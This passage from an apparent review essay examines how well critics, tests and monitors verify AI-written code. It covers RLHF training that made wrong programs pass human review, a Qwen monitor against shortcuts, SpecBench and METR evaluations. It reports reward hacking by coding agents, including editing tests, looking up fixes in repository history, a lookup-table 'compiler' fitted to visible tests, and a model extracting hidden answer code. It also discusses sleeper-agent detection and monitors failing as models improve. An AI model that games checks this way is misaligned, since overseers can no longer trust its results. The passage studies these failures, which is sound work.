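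The researchers also tried to get more usable results from the tests. Rerunning 18 failed tests in more faithful software environments fixed none of them, because the tests themselves were faulty. With a system for repairing tests, the researchers could use generated tests to decide 16 of 32 Django submissions, up from 13 but fewer than they had planned for. They found no test that passed on the agent's patch and failed on the official solution, which would have suggested that Gemini, which could see the patch, had written tests to suit it. Tests written without seeing the patch performed worse.

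Another option is to let the reviewer investigate for itself, as OpenAI's Codex reviewer does. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 tools for searching the repository and running code, and tested it on 40 submissions from GPT-5.4 and 20 from Gemini. It was wrong on 36% of the GPT-5.4 submissions it decided and 11% of the Gemini ones, compared with 46% and 33% for the cascade on the same submissions. But it decided only about half the cases, and may have left out the hard ones. It also used 58 to 84 times as many prompt tokens as the cascade's reviewer, although it ran fewer than one tool command per submission on average. A reviewer that used the tools more might do better.

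### Why this isn't a scaling curve

Reviewer size did not predict quality in this experiment. With unchecked notes, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had the lowest recall, 0.28, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama had the highest, 0.70. But Llama also had the highest false-alarm rate, so the gap in recall mainly reflects how readily each model rejected patches. The smallest model did worst when scored by recall minus false-alarm rate. The exact order means little, however, because there were only 32 correct patches and a single decision moves the false-alarm rate by about three percentage points.

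The six reviewers also come from different developers and generations, and one specialises in code. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT at several sizes using the same method, which makes size a much more plausible explanation for the differences they found. Guo and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of size, and their results don't rule out that a larger version of one of these reviewers would do better.

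The experiment provides even less evidence about the effect of stronger code writers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were the only writers with real defects to catch, and their submissions covered different sets of issues. The researchers did not systematically vary the writer's strength, unlike studies of oversight across a capability gap, which try to do this. So we can't tell whether a reviewer would do worse as the writer improved, or how much better the tests would need to be to compensate.

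The evidence on real defects is also limited to Python, and no human judges took part. A patch counted as correct if it passed the official tests, but Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some patches pass without solving the issue. If a reviewer rejected such a patch for a good reason, the rejection would still count as a false alarm.

### Small critics that guide larger agents

A critic that can't judge a finished patch might still help the code writer produce a better one. Bad advice does less damage in this role, because the writer can ignore it or find out it doesn't work. A critic that helps in this way lowers the flaw rate in the formula for missed flaws but doesn't raise recall. The developer still has to decide whether each finished patch is correct.

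In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to guide six larger coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the issue and the record of the agent's work so far. It looks for 12 kinds of error, such as misunderstanding the problem or repeating a step for no reason, and gives a sentence or two of general advice. Its instructions forbid suggesting code or commands. The agent then continues, and the official tests determine whether its final patch resolves the issue.

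The small critics first learned to imitate critiques written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 4-billion-parameter critic then went through a second stage of training, in which it wrote ten critiques at each point, another model picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained the critic to prefer the best over the worst.

The table shows the share of 500 SWE-bench issues that each agent resolved:

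| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Trained 8B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 37.6% |

The better of the two trained critics added between 5.6 and 16.0 points. These figures are slightly inflated because each comes from whichever advice frequency, every five or ten steps, worked better for that combination, but this is unlikely to explain gains this large. Training was essential, since the untrained critic usually helped only a little and made GPT-OSS-120B worse.

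Some of the improvement required no insight into code. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted its work in 36% of runs alone and in 83% with the 8-billion-parameter critic. After 100 of the 150 steps, the critic is instructed to recommend submitting any useful work before time runs out. A timed reminder might have produced part of that gain. But o3-mini already submitted its work in over 99% of runs, and the same critic still raised the share of issues it resolved by about 10 percentage points.

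The critics often helped by noticing that the agent was stuck. In one case, the agent kept using an editing command that inserted extra copies of the same function into a Django file. The critic pointed out the repetition and told the agent to edit the file another way. Ten steps later, the agent submitted a correct patch. A model doesn't need to be better at programming than the agent to notice this kind of mistake.

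After the first stage of training, a separate model rated 29% of the small critic's guidance as correct and specific, 53% as pointing in the right direction but too vague, and 18% as wrong. It rated 67% of Opus's guidance as correct and specific. The agents still benefited from a critic like this, but a judge who relied on it to approve or reject finished code would fare much worse.

The ban on specific suggestions helps keep the critic's contribution separate from the agent's. When Opus itself was the critic and could give detailed advice, Qwen3-32B resolved 40.6% of issues, compared with 26.8% when Opus gave only general guidance. But in 23 of 50 runs the researchers examined, the agent had copied more than 30% of the lines in its final patch from Opus's detailed advice.

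The small critics also owe much of their skill to Opus, a far more capable model, so their success doesn't show that a weak model's own knowledge is enough. The agents were larger than their critics, but none resolved more than 22% of the issues alone. The experiment didn't test whether a small critic would help a code writer as strong as GPT-5.4. The four agents that started at around 20% gained anywhere from about 6 to 16 points, so we can't use their starting scores to predict how much a stronger writer would gain.

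### Does the writer need the critic, or just another try?

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak critic can help a stronger model without solving or judging the task, as long as it suggests a useful direction. They tested this on science questions, instruction-following and mathematics, but not on code. A strong model answered, a smaller one criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on the science questions, from 61.6% to 72.1% on instruction-following, and from 71.7% to 75.0% in mathematics, where the gain was two problems out of 60.

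The main difficulty is that the strong model never revised its answers without a critique, so its improvement might have come just from looking at its work again. Another comparison makes this more likely. On instruction-following, the strong model had 16 attempts per task and succeeded if any of them was correct. It succeeded on 77.8% of tasks alone, 90.8% when it revised each answer using a critique of that answer, and 88.5% when it used one randomly chosen critique for all 16 answers. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the critic finding what was wrong with a particular answer. On the science questions, however, using a random critique produced only about half of the gain.

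Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a helpful critique, so that it would no longer need one. Its average score on instruction following rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. Its score on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

This training kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so it required a way to tell which answers were correct. For code, that would usually mean good tests. Weak critics may be useful alongside such tests, but this method doesn't remove the need for the tests.

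The critics in *A-ProS* had a similar advantage. When GPT-4 or GPT-5 submitted a program that failed, the critic received the online judge's verdict. For the ICPC World Finals problems, it could also see the input that caused the failure and the correct output. The critic had to explain a known failure, which is much easier than deciding whether a program contains a bug.

A critic can find a real error and still give bad advice on fixing it. On one problem from the programming contest site Codeforces, GPT-4's program missed some of the required answers. Llama-3.3-70B noticed this but recommended checking every possibility, and GPT-4's next three programs exceeded the time limit. With DeepSeek-R1 as its critic, GPT-4 found a fast solution on its fourth and last attempt. GPT-5 solved the problem on its first attempt, before any critic reviewed its work.

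On the World Finals problems, the choice of critic made less difference to GPT-5 than to GPT-4, which might suggest that stronger coding models depend less on good criticism. The evidence from 200 Codeforces problems is weaker. Switching from the worst critic to the best raised the number of problems solved from 73 to 82 for GPT-5 and from 42 to 52 for GPT-4. The relative gain was again smaller for GPT-5, but the absolute gains were almost identical. None of the differences between critics on these problems was statistically significant.

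Both writers solved more of the 167 World Finals problems after three rounds of feedback. GPT-5 went from 39 to between 85 and 90, depending on the critic, and GPT-4 went from 15 to between 31 and 38. But in every round the writer also got the judge's verdict and another attempt. The experiment had no baseline in which the writer tried again with only the verdict, so we can't tell how many of the extra solutions needed a critic.

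## When training on human approval makes wrong programs look right

One checker caught most of the wrong math solutions written by a small model but missed most of those written by a stronger model. Results like this lead people to say that stronger models' work is harder to review, but that can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

- The task is harder. People give better models more difficult work, and a mistake in a large database migration is hard to spot whoever made it. To rule this out, researchers have to compare solutions to the same tasks.
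- The code is less readable, with long functions, deep nesting or little explanation. Researchers can measure this on the code itself or, better, by testing how well people understand it. Correct programs can be unreadable too.
- Training has shaped the code to get past a reviewer. Here the evidence has to come from one model before and after training, with judges accepting more of its wrong programs afterwards.
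- The model intends to mislead. A higher acceptance rate can't establish this. Researchers would need signs that the model recognises the flaw and hides it, for example by writing worse code when it expects nobody to run it.

### Two easy tests as a stand-in for a human rater

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human judges to compare models' output before and after RLHF. Half of the study covered questions about long stories, and the other half covered code. The code writer was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model far weaker than today's coding agents, so the size of the effect is now mostly of historical interest.

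The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The researchers first trained the model to imitate reference solutions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They compared the programs it wrote before and after this second stage.

The researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they used a rule that imitated a human rater. In a pilot study, their evaluators had judged programs mainly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the model's early programs passed most often. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of human evaluators, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator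 and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human verdicts, so the rule predicted human approval better than correctness did.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the code. A fully confident verdict earned them $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program.

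The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model was trained, but the share that were correct barely increased. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 47.9% of the programs it wrote after training, up from 29.6% before. Across all problems, 45.7% of evaluators' verdicts were wrong after training, up from 31.3%.

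The unaided judge's recall fell from about 70% to 52%. Under the formula for missed flaws, the flaw rate would have had to fall by nearly 40% to keep missed flaws from rising, but it hardly changed.

The evaluators took at least as much care with the later programs, spending 558 seconds instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests, but nine of the ten made more mistakes. With only ten evaluators, the increase in mistakes barely reached statistical significance, and it might have been noticeably larger or smaller with another group of students.

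### What the trained model's programs looked like

In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Tickets cost 25 roubles, and each customer has a single note worth 25, 50 or 100. Before training, the model's program looked at the notes of the previous two customers without checking that there were two, and evaluators easily saw the mistake. After training, its program included that check. It was still wrong, but it passed all five tests the evaluators wrote.

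Evaluators often began by looking for edge-case mistakes like this, and the trained model made fewer of them. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. On another problem, the model's program before training had its main logic in a function called "check", where evaluators could quickly find the error. The program it wrote after training used nested loops and conditions. Evaluators struggled to follow it and relied on their own tests instead, which it passed.

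People may have accepted some of the trained model's wrong programs because they were closer to correct than the earlier ones. In one of the paper's examples, the earlier program passed no official tests and the later one passed about a quarter. But this can't be the explanation on the problem with the "check" function, where the later program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one.

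### Does the model have to learn anything about people?

The reward depended on two easy tests, so training reduced the errors that easy tests reveal but not the others. People who check code with easy tests will then see fewer failures, even if the model has learned nothing about people. The results therefore don't require anything as elaborate as the phrase "learn to mislead" suggests. The danger for RLHF is the same either way, since the errors that remain are the ones the rater doesn't notice.

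This explanation works less well for readability, because the two tests give the same result however a program is laid out. Training may have let the model drift from the tidy style of its reference solutions, since the reward did not favour that style. Human raters might have marked down tangled nested loops, so training on real human ratings could have produced more readable code than this rule did.

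As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for passing all the APPS tests, and had people judge its answers to 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose much less than under the two-test reward. So the main cause was the gap between what the reward measured and what the researchers wanted, not reinforcement learning itself. A stronger independent check during training narrows that gap, although models can learn to exploit automatic tests too.

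### Criticism of the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found problems serious enough, in their view, to undermine its conclusions. The worst problems are in the half of the experiment that used stories. The code cut the stories given to the model so short that, in 86–88% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible.

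Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and changed the prompts. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at around 50%. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part of that experiment that used human judges.

The programming half has milder versions of the same fault. The software cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit could encourage dense code, which might explain some of the loss of readability. The critics didn't rerun this half. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, an online forum version of their critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

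The control experiment also suggests that the length limits alone don't explain why people accepted so many more wrong programs under the two-test reward. Wen and colleagues probably kept the same limits in the control, where they rewarded programs for passing every test. The limits could still have made the effect larger, because a model given only half a problem may be able to pass the easy tests but not the hard ones.

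The forum version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who say they made the reward flawed on purpose, to imitate weak supervision, and never prompted or rewarded the model to deceive people. They add that cutting off long text is common in widely used training software. A commenter objects that the paper had presented its setup as ordinary practice and that other researchers had cited it as such. This objection seems fair, because a reward based on two easy tests is a reasonable way to study weak supervision but isn't what most people mean by a standard RLHF process.

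The programming result therefore supports only the conclusion that reinforcement learning with a reward about as shallow as a hurried person's check can produce wrong programs that hurried people accept. How often ordinary RLHF does this, and how strongly, is unknown.

The experiment also doesn't show that critique assistance fails, because the evaluators had no critic. The researchers disabled copying so that nobody could paste a program into ChatGPT. They measured how badly a judge might need help. A critic that suggested one harder input could have exposed many of these errors, but we don't know how many of the 47.9% it would have caught. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, critiques helped people find flaws that a writer had deliberately hidden.

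### Is newer models' code harder to read?

Measuring the readability of code doesn't require judging whether it is correct, so comparisons between model generations are easier to find. Several come from Sonar, which sells code-analysis software and so has an interest in finding problems. Sonar has many models write solutions to the same set of about 4,400 Java tasks.

Sonar uses two measures of complexity. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through the code. Cognitive complexity gives extra weight to nested logic, which people find hard to follow. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, compared two successive Claude models, and Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, did the same for more recent OpenAI models:

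| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| Lines of code | 288,126 | 370,816 | 702,720 | 750,198 |
| Cyclomatic complexity per 1,000 lines | 193 | 220 | 251 | 220 |
| Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines | 147 | 128 | 151 | 143 |
| Comments | 16.4% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

In both pairs, the newer model passed more tests but wrote more code with fewer comments. Its code wasn't consistently more complex per line, and it was simpler by the cognitive measure.

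The amount of code is the more striking change. GPT-4o wrote about 210,000 lines for these tasks, so a reviewer of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions would have about three and a half times as much to read. The growth hasn't been steady. Sonar reports 490,010 lines for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its *New data on code quality* gives 974,379 for GPT-5.2 High, well above both GPT-5.6 models. Different reasoning settings may explain some of this variation. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same generation as Sol, wrote 18% fewer lines but had higher cognitive complexity per line.

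Fewer comments may not make code harder to understand. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people built a small game with a coding agent, and those whose code had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood their code better. This is only a correlation, since people who understood the task well might have asked the agent for simpler code.

Some newer bugs may also be harder to see in readable code. Sonar's software flagged 352 concurrency problems per million lines of Sol's code, up from 165 in GPT-5.5's. These are mistakes in the interaction between parts of a program that run at the same time. They may cause a failure only occasionally, so a person can easily miss them when reading or running the code. A model could produce more of them without any training to please reviewers, for instance by choosing more ambitious designs.

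Short, separate tasks don't show what happens as a program grows. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had coding agents build programs in stages, adding features to their own earlier code each time. They measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns, and "structural erosion", which rises when an agent keeps adding logic to functions that are already complicated. They calculate erosion in two steps:

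mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160 and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, for a total of 240. Erosion is therefore 160 ÷ 240, or about 67%.

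| Model | Stages passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |

OpenAI's newer models wrote much cleaner code than its older ones, while Anthropic's newer models wrote slightly worse code. The changes between Opus models are small compared with the variation between programs, but the table doesn't support the idea that each new generation must write messier code. Across all the agents, Orlanski and colleagues found about twice as much erosion as in 473 open-source Python projects, and the code usually got worse as the agents extended it. Asking the agents for cleaner code improved their initial code but didn't slow its decline.

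Comparisons with human code also depend on the programming language. In *code_transformed* (2025), every model wrote more complex Python solutions to algorithmic problems than people did, but all except one wrote simpler C and C++ solutions.

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. They estimate that adoption raised cognitive complexity by about 42% and static-analysis warnings by about 30%. The estimates adjust for the number of lines, so larger codebases don't fully explain the increase. But most of the adopting projects started using Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and the researchers don't know which models they used, so the study can't show whether stronger agents write code that is harder to understand.

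None of these measurements shows that the code misleads anyone. Judges may need an hour to read a long program and still reach the right verdict, or they may accept a short, clear program that is wrong because they forgot to test it on an empty list. To find out whether poor readability is what misleads judges, researchers could take wrong programs that judges had accepted, rewrite them clearly without changing what they do, and show them to new judges. If acceptance dropped sharply, poor readability would be the main cause. If it stayed high, the errors would be hard to spot even in clear code.

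### Evidence of intent

Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its output. Earlier researchers had built the probe from a model's activity on two statements, one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it denies this. The probe worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

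On the model trained with the two-test reward, the same approach did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues replaced the original probe with a small neural network and tried many settings. They conclude that a detector that works on deliberately planted behaviour may fail on misleading behaviour that emerges from training. There may also have been nothing like intent to detect. If the model had only learned to write programs that pass easy tests, its internal activity might be much the same whether the program was right or wrong.

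The sleeper agent shows that a model can write flawed code on cue, but its developers trained it to do so. People can also try to mislead a reviewer. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) tests whether a deceptive description sways AI reviewers when the vulnerable code stays the same.

A coding agent may also do things that nobody authorised. It can do them openly, so unauthorised actions aren't by themselves evidence of deception. We also can't infer from them whether people or critics find the agent's programs harder to review.

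## Qwen's coding agents: checks that fail as the model improves

Wen and colleagues found that their model misled people much less when its reward required passing every test instead of the two easiest. But a coding agent that can search a repository, run commands and sometimes use the internet can pass tests without solving the problem. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes its attempts to prevent this and concludes that no fixed reward check stays effective as the coding model improves, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks alongside it.

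### How a check stops working

A check used to train a code-writing model must take little enough compute to run on a huge number of attempts. It must also be faithful, meaning it reflects what the user wanted, and robust, meaning it stays accurate while the model trains to score well on it.

The Qwen Team argues that none of the usual checks is scalable, faithful to what users want, and robust against exploitation all at once. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but cover only a small part of what users want. A model acting as judge also scales well and can consider the whole request, but a model in training can learn to get high ratings from it. Human experts are faithful and robust, but can't review enough attempts. They seem less robust than the team suggests, because experienced Python users often accepted wrong programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

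A check that works at first can fail during training in the following way:

1. Early on, the easiest way for the model to score higher is to write better code, so the score and the quality of the code rise together.
2. Some attempts then satisfy the check without doing the task. The reward is the same for these as for honest solutions, so training makes them more likely too.
3. As shortcuts spread, the score stays high or keeps rising while the share of honest solutions stalls or falls.
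4. Developers repair the check. It guides training again until the model finds another gap.

A check can also fail without cheating. If nearly every attempt passes, the score no longer separates good code from better code, so the model has little left to learn from it.

### Tests that ask for the wrong thing

The Qwen Team's main experiments concern software repair, with tasks drawn from real pull requests that fixed an issue. An automated process separates the developers' fix from their tests and restores the old code, and the agent then has to solve the issue. The process keeps a test script only if the old code fails it and the developers' fix passes.

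This doesn't guarantee that the tests match the request. One task's entire description was "do-while loop", but its tests also covered operators that the description didn't mention. Another task's tests required a message with a spelling mistake. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites other studies that found wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches in similar evaluations.

To remove such tasks, the researchers built a quality judge, an agent that explores the repository and decides whether the task description is clear and the tests match it. When the judge was given worked examples and the developers' fix, its F1 score against human annotations was 91% for clarity and 81% for matching tests. Training on the tasks it approved improved a Qwen model's results on two variants of SWE-bench and made little difference on a third.

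### Seven kinds of shortcut

Even a good test checks only the finished code, not how the agent arrived at it, so the researchers had an automated reviewer examine the full record of each attempt. They had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

| Shortcut | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed | Correlation with passing |
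|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% | −0.036 |
| Changing the tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% | −0.051 |
| Changing how the tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% | −0.113 |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | −0.112 |
| Choosing a patch by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% | −0.023 |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | +0.054 |
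| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% | +0.010 |

All seven correlations are close to zero, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no association. The Qwen Team still sees a clear split, though, between the first five shortcuts, which its precautions had made less rewarding, and the last two, in which the agent looks for the answer. A negative correlation doesn't show that a shortcut was useless, because agents may try shortcuts mostly on tasks they are already failing.

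The categories are also broad. In the paper's example of changing the tests, an agent working on Django created a separate test file to reproduce the bug, despite an instruction to leave the tests alone. That might have interfered with the grading, but many developers would do the same for honest reasons.

### Adding a monitor

The researchers then trained a Qwen model with a monitor that checked the agent's commands, internet access and file changes for suspicious patterns, such as opening the pull request that contained the original fix. When the monitor found one, the model received less reward. Periodically, another agent reviewed a sample of recent attempts, prioritizing those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The researchers added any recurring new shortcut to the monitor's list of patterns before training continued.

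A "hacked" solution is one that passes the tests but triggers the monitor, and a "clean" solution passes without triggering it:

| SWE-bench variant | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
| Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
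| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The share of attempts that passed the tests, counting both clean and hacked solutions, fell from about 69% to 61%, so a company that looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. In the run without the monitor, the test score could stay high while the share of clean solutions dropped sharply late in training. This is the paper's clearest evidence of a check that stops working. Because the drop came late, the size of the monitor's benefit depends on when the researchers stopped training.

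The paper's introduction credits the improvement to the quality judge and the monitor together, but this comparison is between training with and without the monitor, so it can't show how much the quality judge contributed.

A more serious problem is that the same monitor was used both in training and to classify solutions as clean. If the model had learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect, solutions using them would have counted as clean. I think much of the improvement is probably real, because it is difficult to hide shortcuts from a log of commands and file changes, and the regular reviews also covered attempts that hadn't triggered the monitor. The result would be much more convincing if a separate group of people had checked a sample of the clean solutions.

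### Judging web pages and whole projects

Tests are a poor measure of whether a web page looks good, so the Qwen Team used models to judge pages. The first version of the judge graded screenshots and source code against a checklist averaging 26 items. Across 671 tasks, its ranking of eight models was close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on the judge model. But it agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons between models. Ties may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a judge can rank models well on average and often be wrong about individual pages, which matters because training assigns rewards page by page.

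During training, models learned to raise this judge's scores by writing longer and longer code. The researchers replaced it with an interactive judge. A model plans clicks and other actions, software carries them out in a real browser, and a judge model grades the recorded behaviour along with the code. Models trained with the interactive judge scored higher on test tasks, and their code didn't keep getting longer.

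The Qwen Team says the interactive judge is closer to human evaluation, but gives no figure for its agreement with people. The nearest evidence is indirect, from a model trained on the pages the judge preferred out of every four. Its score on a benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84. The judge's ratings also changed little when the researchers repeated parts of the process, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that it is right.

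For programs built from scratch, the researchers used an evaluator agent that turns the specification into a checklist, inspects the finished project and scores it. They compared its scores with results from the original projects' test suites, not with human judgments. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some fixed the code before grading it or excused failed tests. Better instructions helped, but an even more detailed set made the evaluator worse.

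With the best instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the project with the highest test score 70% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 55% of the time, usually from up to four candidates. Opus was less reliable at deciding whether a project was good enough. The projects it passed averaged only about 62% on the original test suites, although those suites may require details the specification left open.

The evaluator was somewhat useful for choosing training data. Training on projects it had approved raised a Qwen model's score from 11.4 to 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of randomly chosen projects. Training on all the projects, about twice as many, raised the score to 24.8. None of these experiments tested whether the evaluator becomes less accurate as the code writer improves. They compared different evaluators on the same set of projects, just as the CriticGPT size curve compares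 different critics on the same set of inserted bugs.

### Do stronger agents exploit checks more?

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. The researchers measure reward hacking as:

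gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps. The gap was larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

The worst case was a supposed C compiler. The agent used a real compiler to get the correct results for the visible tests, then stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

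Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A weak model may write a program like this simply because it can't write a better one. The smaller gaps therefore show that stronger models write better programs, but not whether those models are less likely to cheat.

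Adding visible tests of how the features work together didn't reliably help. It reduced the gap for one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap for the C compiler by 25 points.

More training or searching against the same check seems to be a clearer cause of exploitation than general ability. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up code for graphics processors. After 10 steps, the measured speed had improved without a real performance gain on 26% of tasks. After 100 steps with the same models, that share had risen to 58%. Zhao and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

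The experiment also included a matched critic, in which each model reviewed its own search for signs of reward hacking. When the model did this after every apparent improvement, the rate of reward hacking fell from 79% to 59% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44% to 65% on a set of algorithm problems.

Evidence from a more recent model suggests the opposite of what SpecBench found. METR (2026), which tests AI models, found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

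The cheating made Sol's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
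| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The first estimate would put Sol roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Sol shows that a very capable model can cheat often, but one model doesn't establish a trend, and METR says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. The rate also includes only the cheating METR detected. METR warns that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less often, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The Qwen Team's hacked rate of 0.56% might also be low for that reason.

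### Is checking now harder than writing?

The Qwen Team says that checking code used to be easier than writing it, but that this is reversing for coding agents, and reliable checking "has become the harder problem". Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say that "Verification can be cheaper than generation", based partly on how many known issues the Codex reviewer found with a small token budget.

The two groups disagree less than it seems because they mean different things by checking. Trębacz and colleagues describe refuting a proposed change, which requires the reviewer to find only one real fault. The Qwen Team is concerned with certifying that a change does everything the user wanted, including what the user never wrote down.

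Anyone could expose the lookup-table compiler by running one program that isn't in the table, but showing that a genuine compiler works correctly is much harder. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written with human supervision. It passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs but failed about 17% of SpecBench's hidden tests. In most of the failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so it could not have revealed this problem.

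The two groups also use checks for different purposes. A deployed reviewer can leave no comment when it finds no fault, but a training reward has to score every attempt. A developer also has to decide whether to merge a change, so being able to refute code easily helps only if the critic looks for the right fault.

Neither group fully establishes its claim. The OpenAI figures cover only issues that an earlier reviewer had found. The Qwen Team doesn't compare the effort of checking code with the effort of writing it. It cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. But the theorem applies equally to programs written by weak models or by people, so it can't show that checking has recently become harder.

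*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that training agents is often limited by verifying what they did rather than by their raw ability. This supports the Qwen Team's practical concern, but checking could be the bottleneck and still take less work than writing. It seems plausible to me that checking takes more work than writing when certifying large programs with vague requirements, but this is unproven for finding a fault in a single patch.

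### One repair or a general rule?

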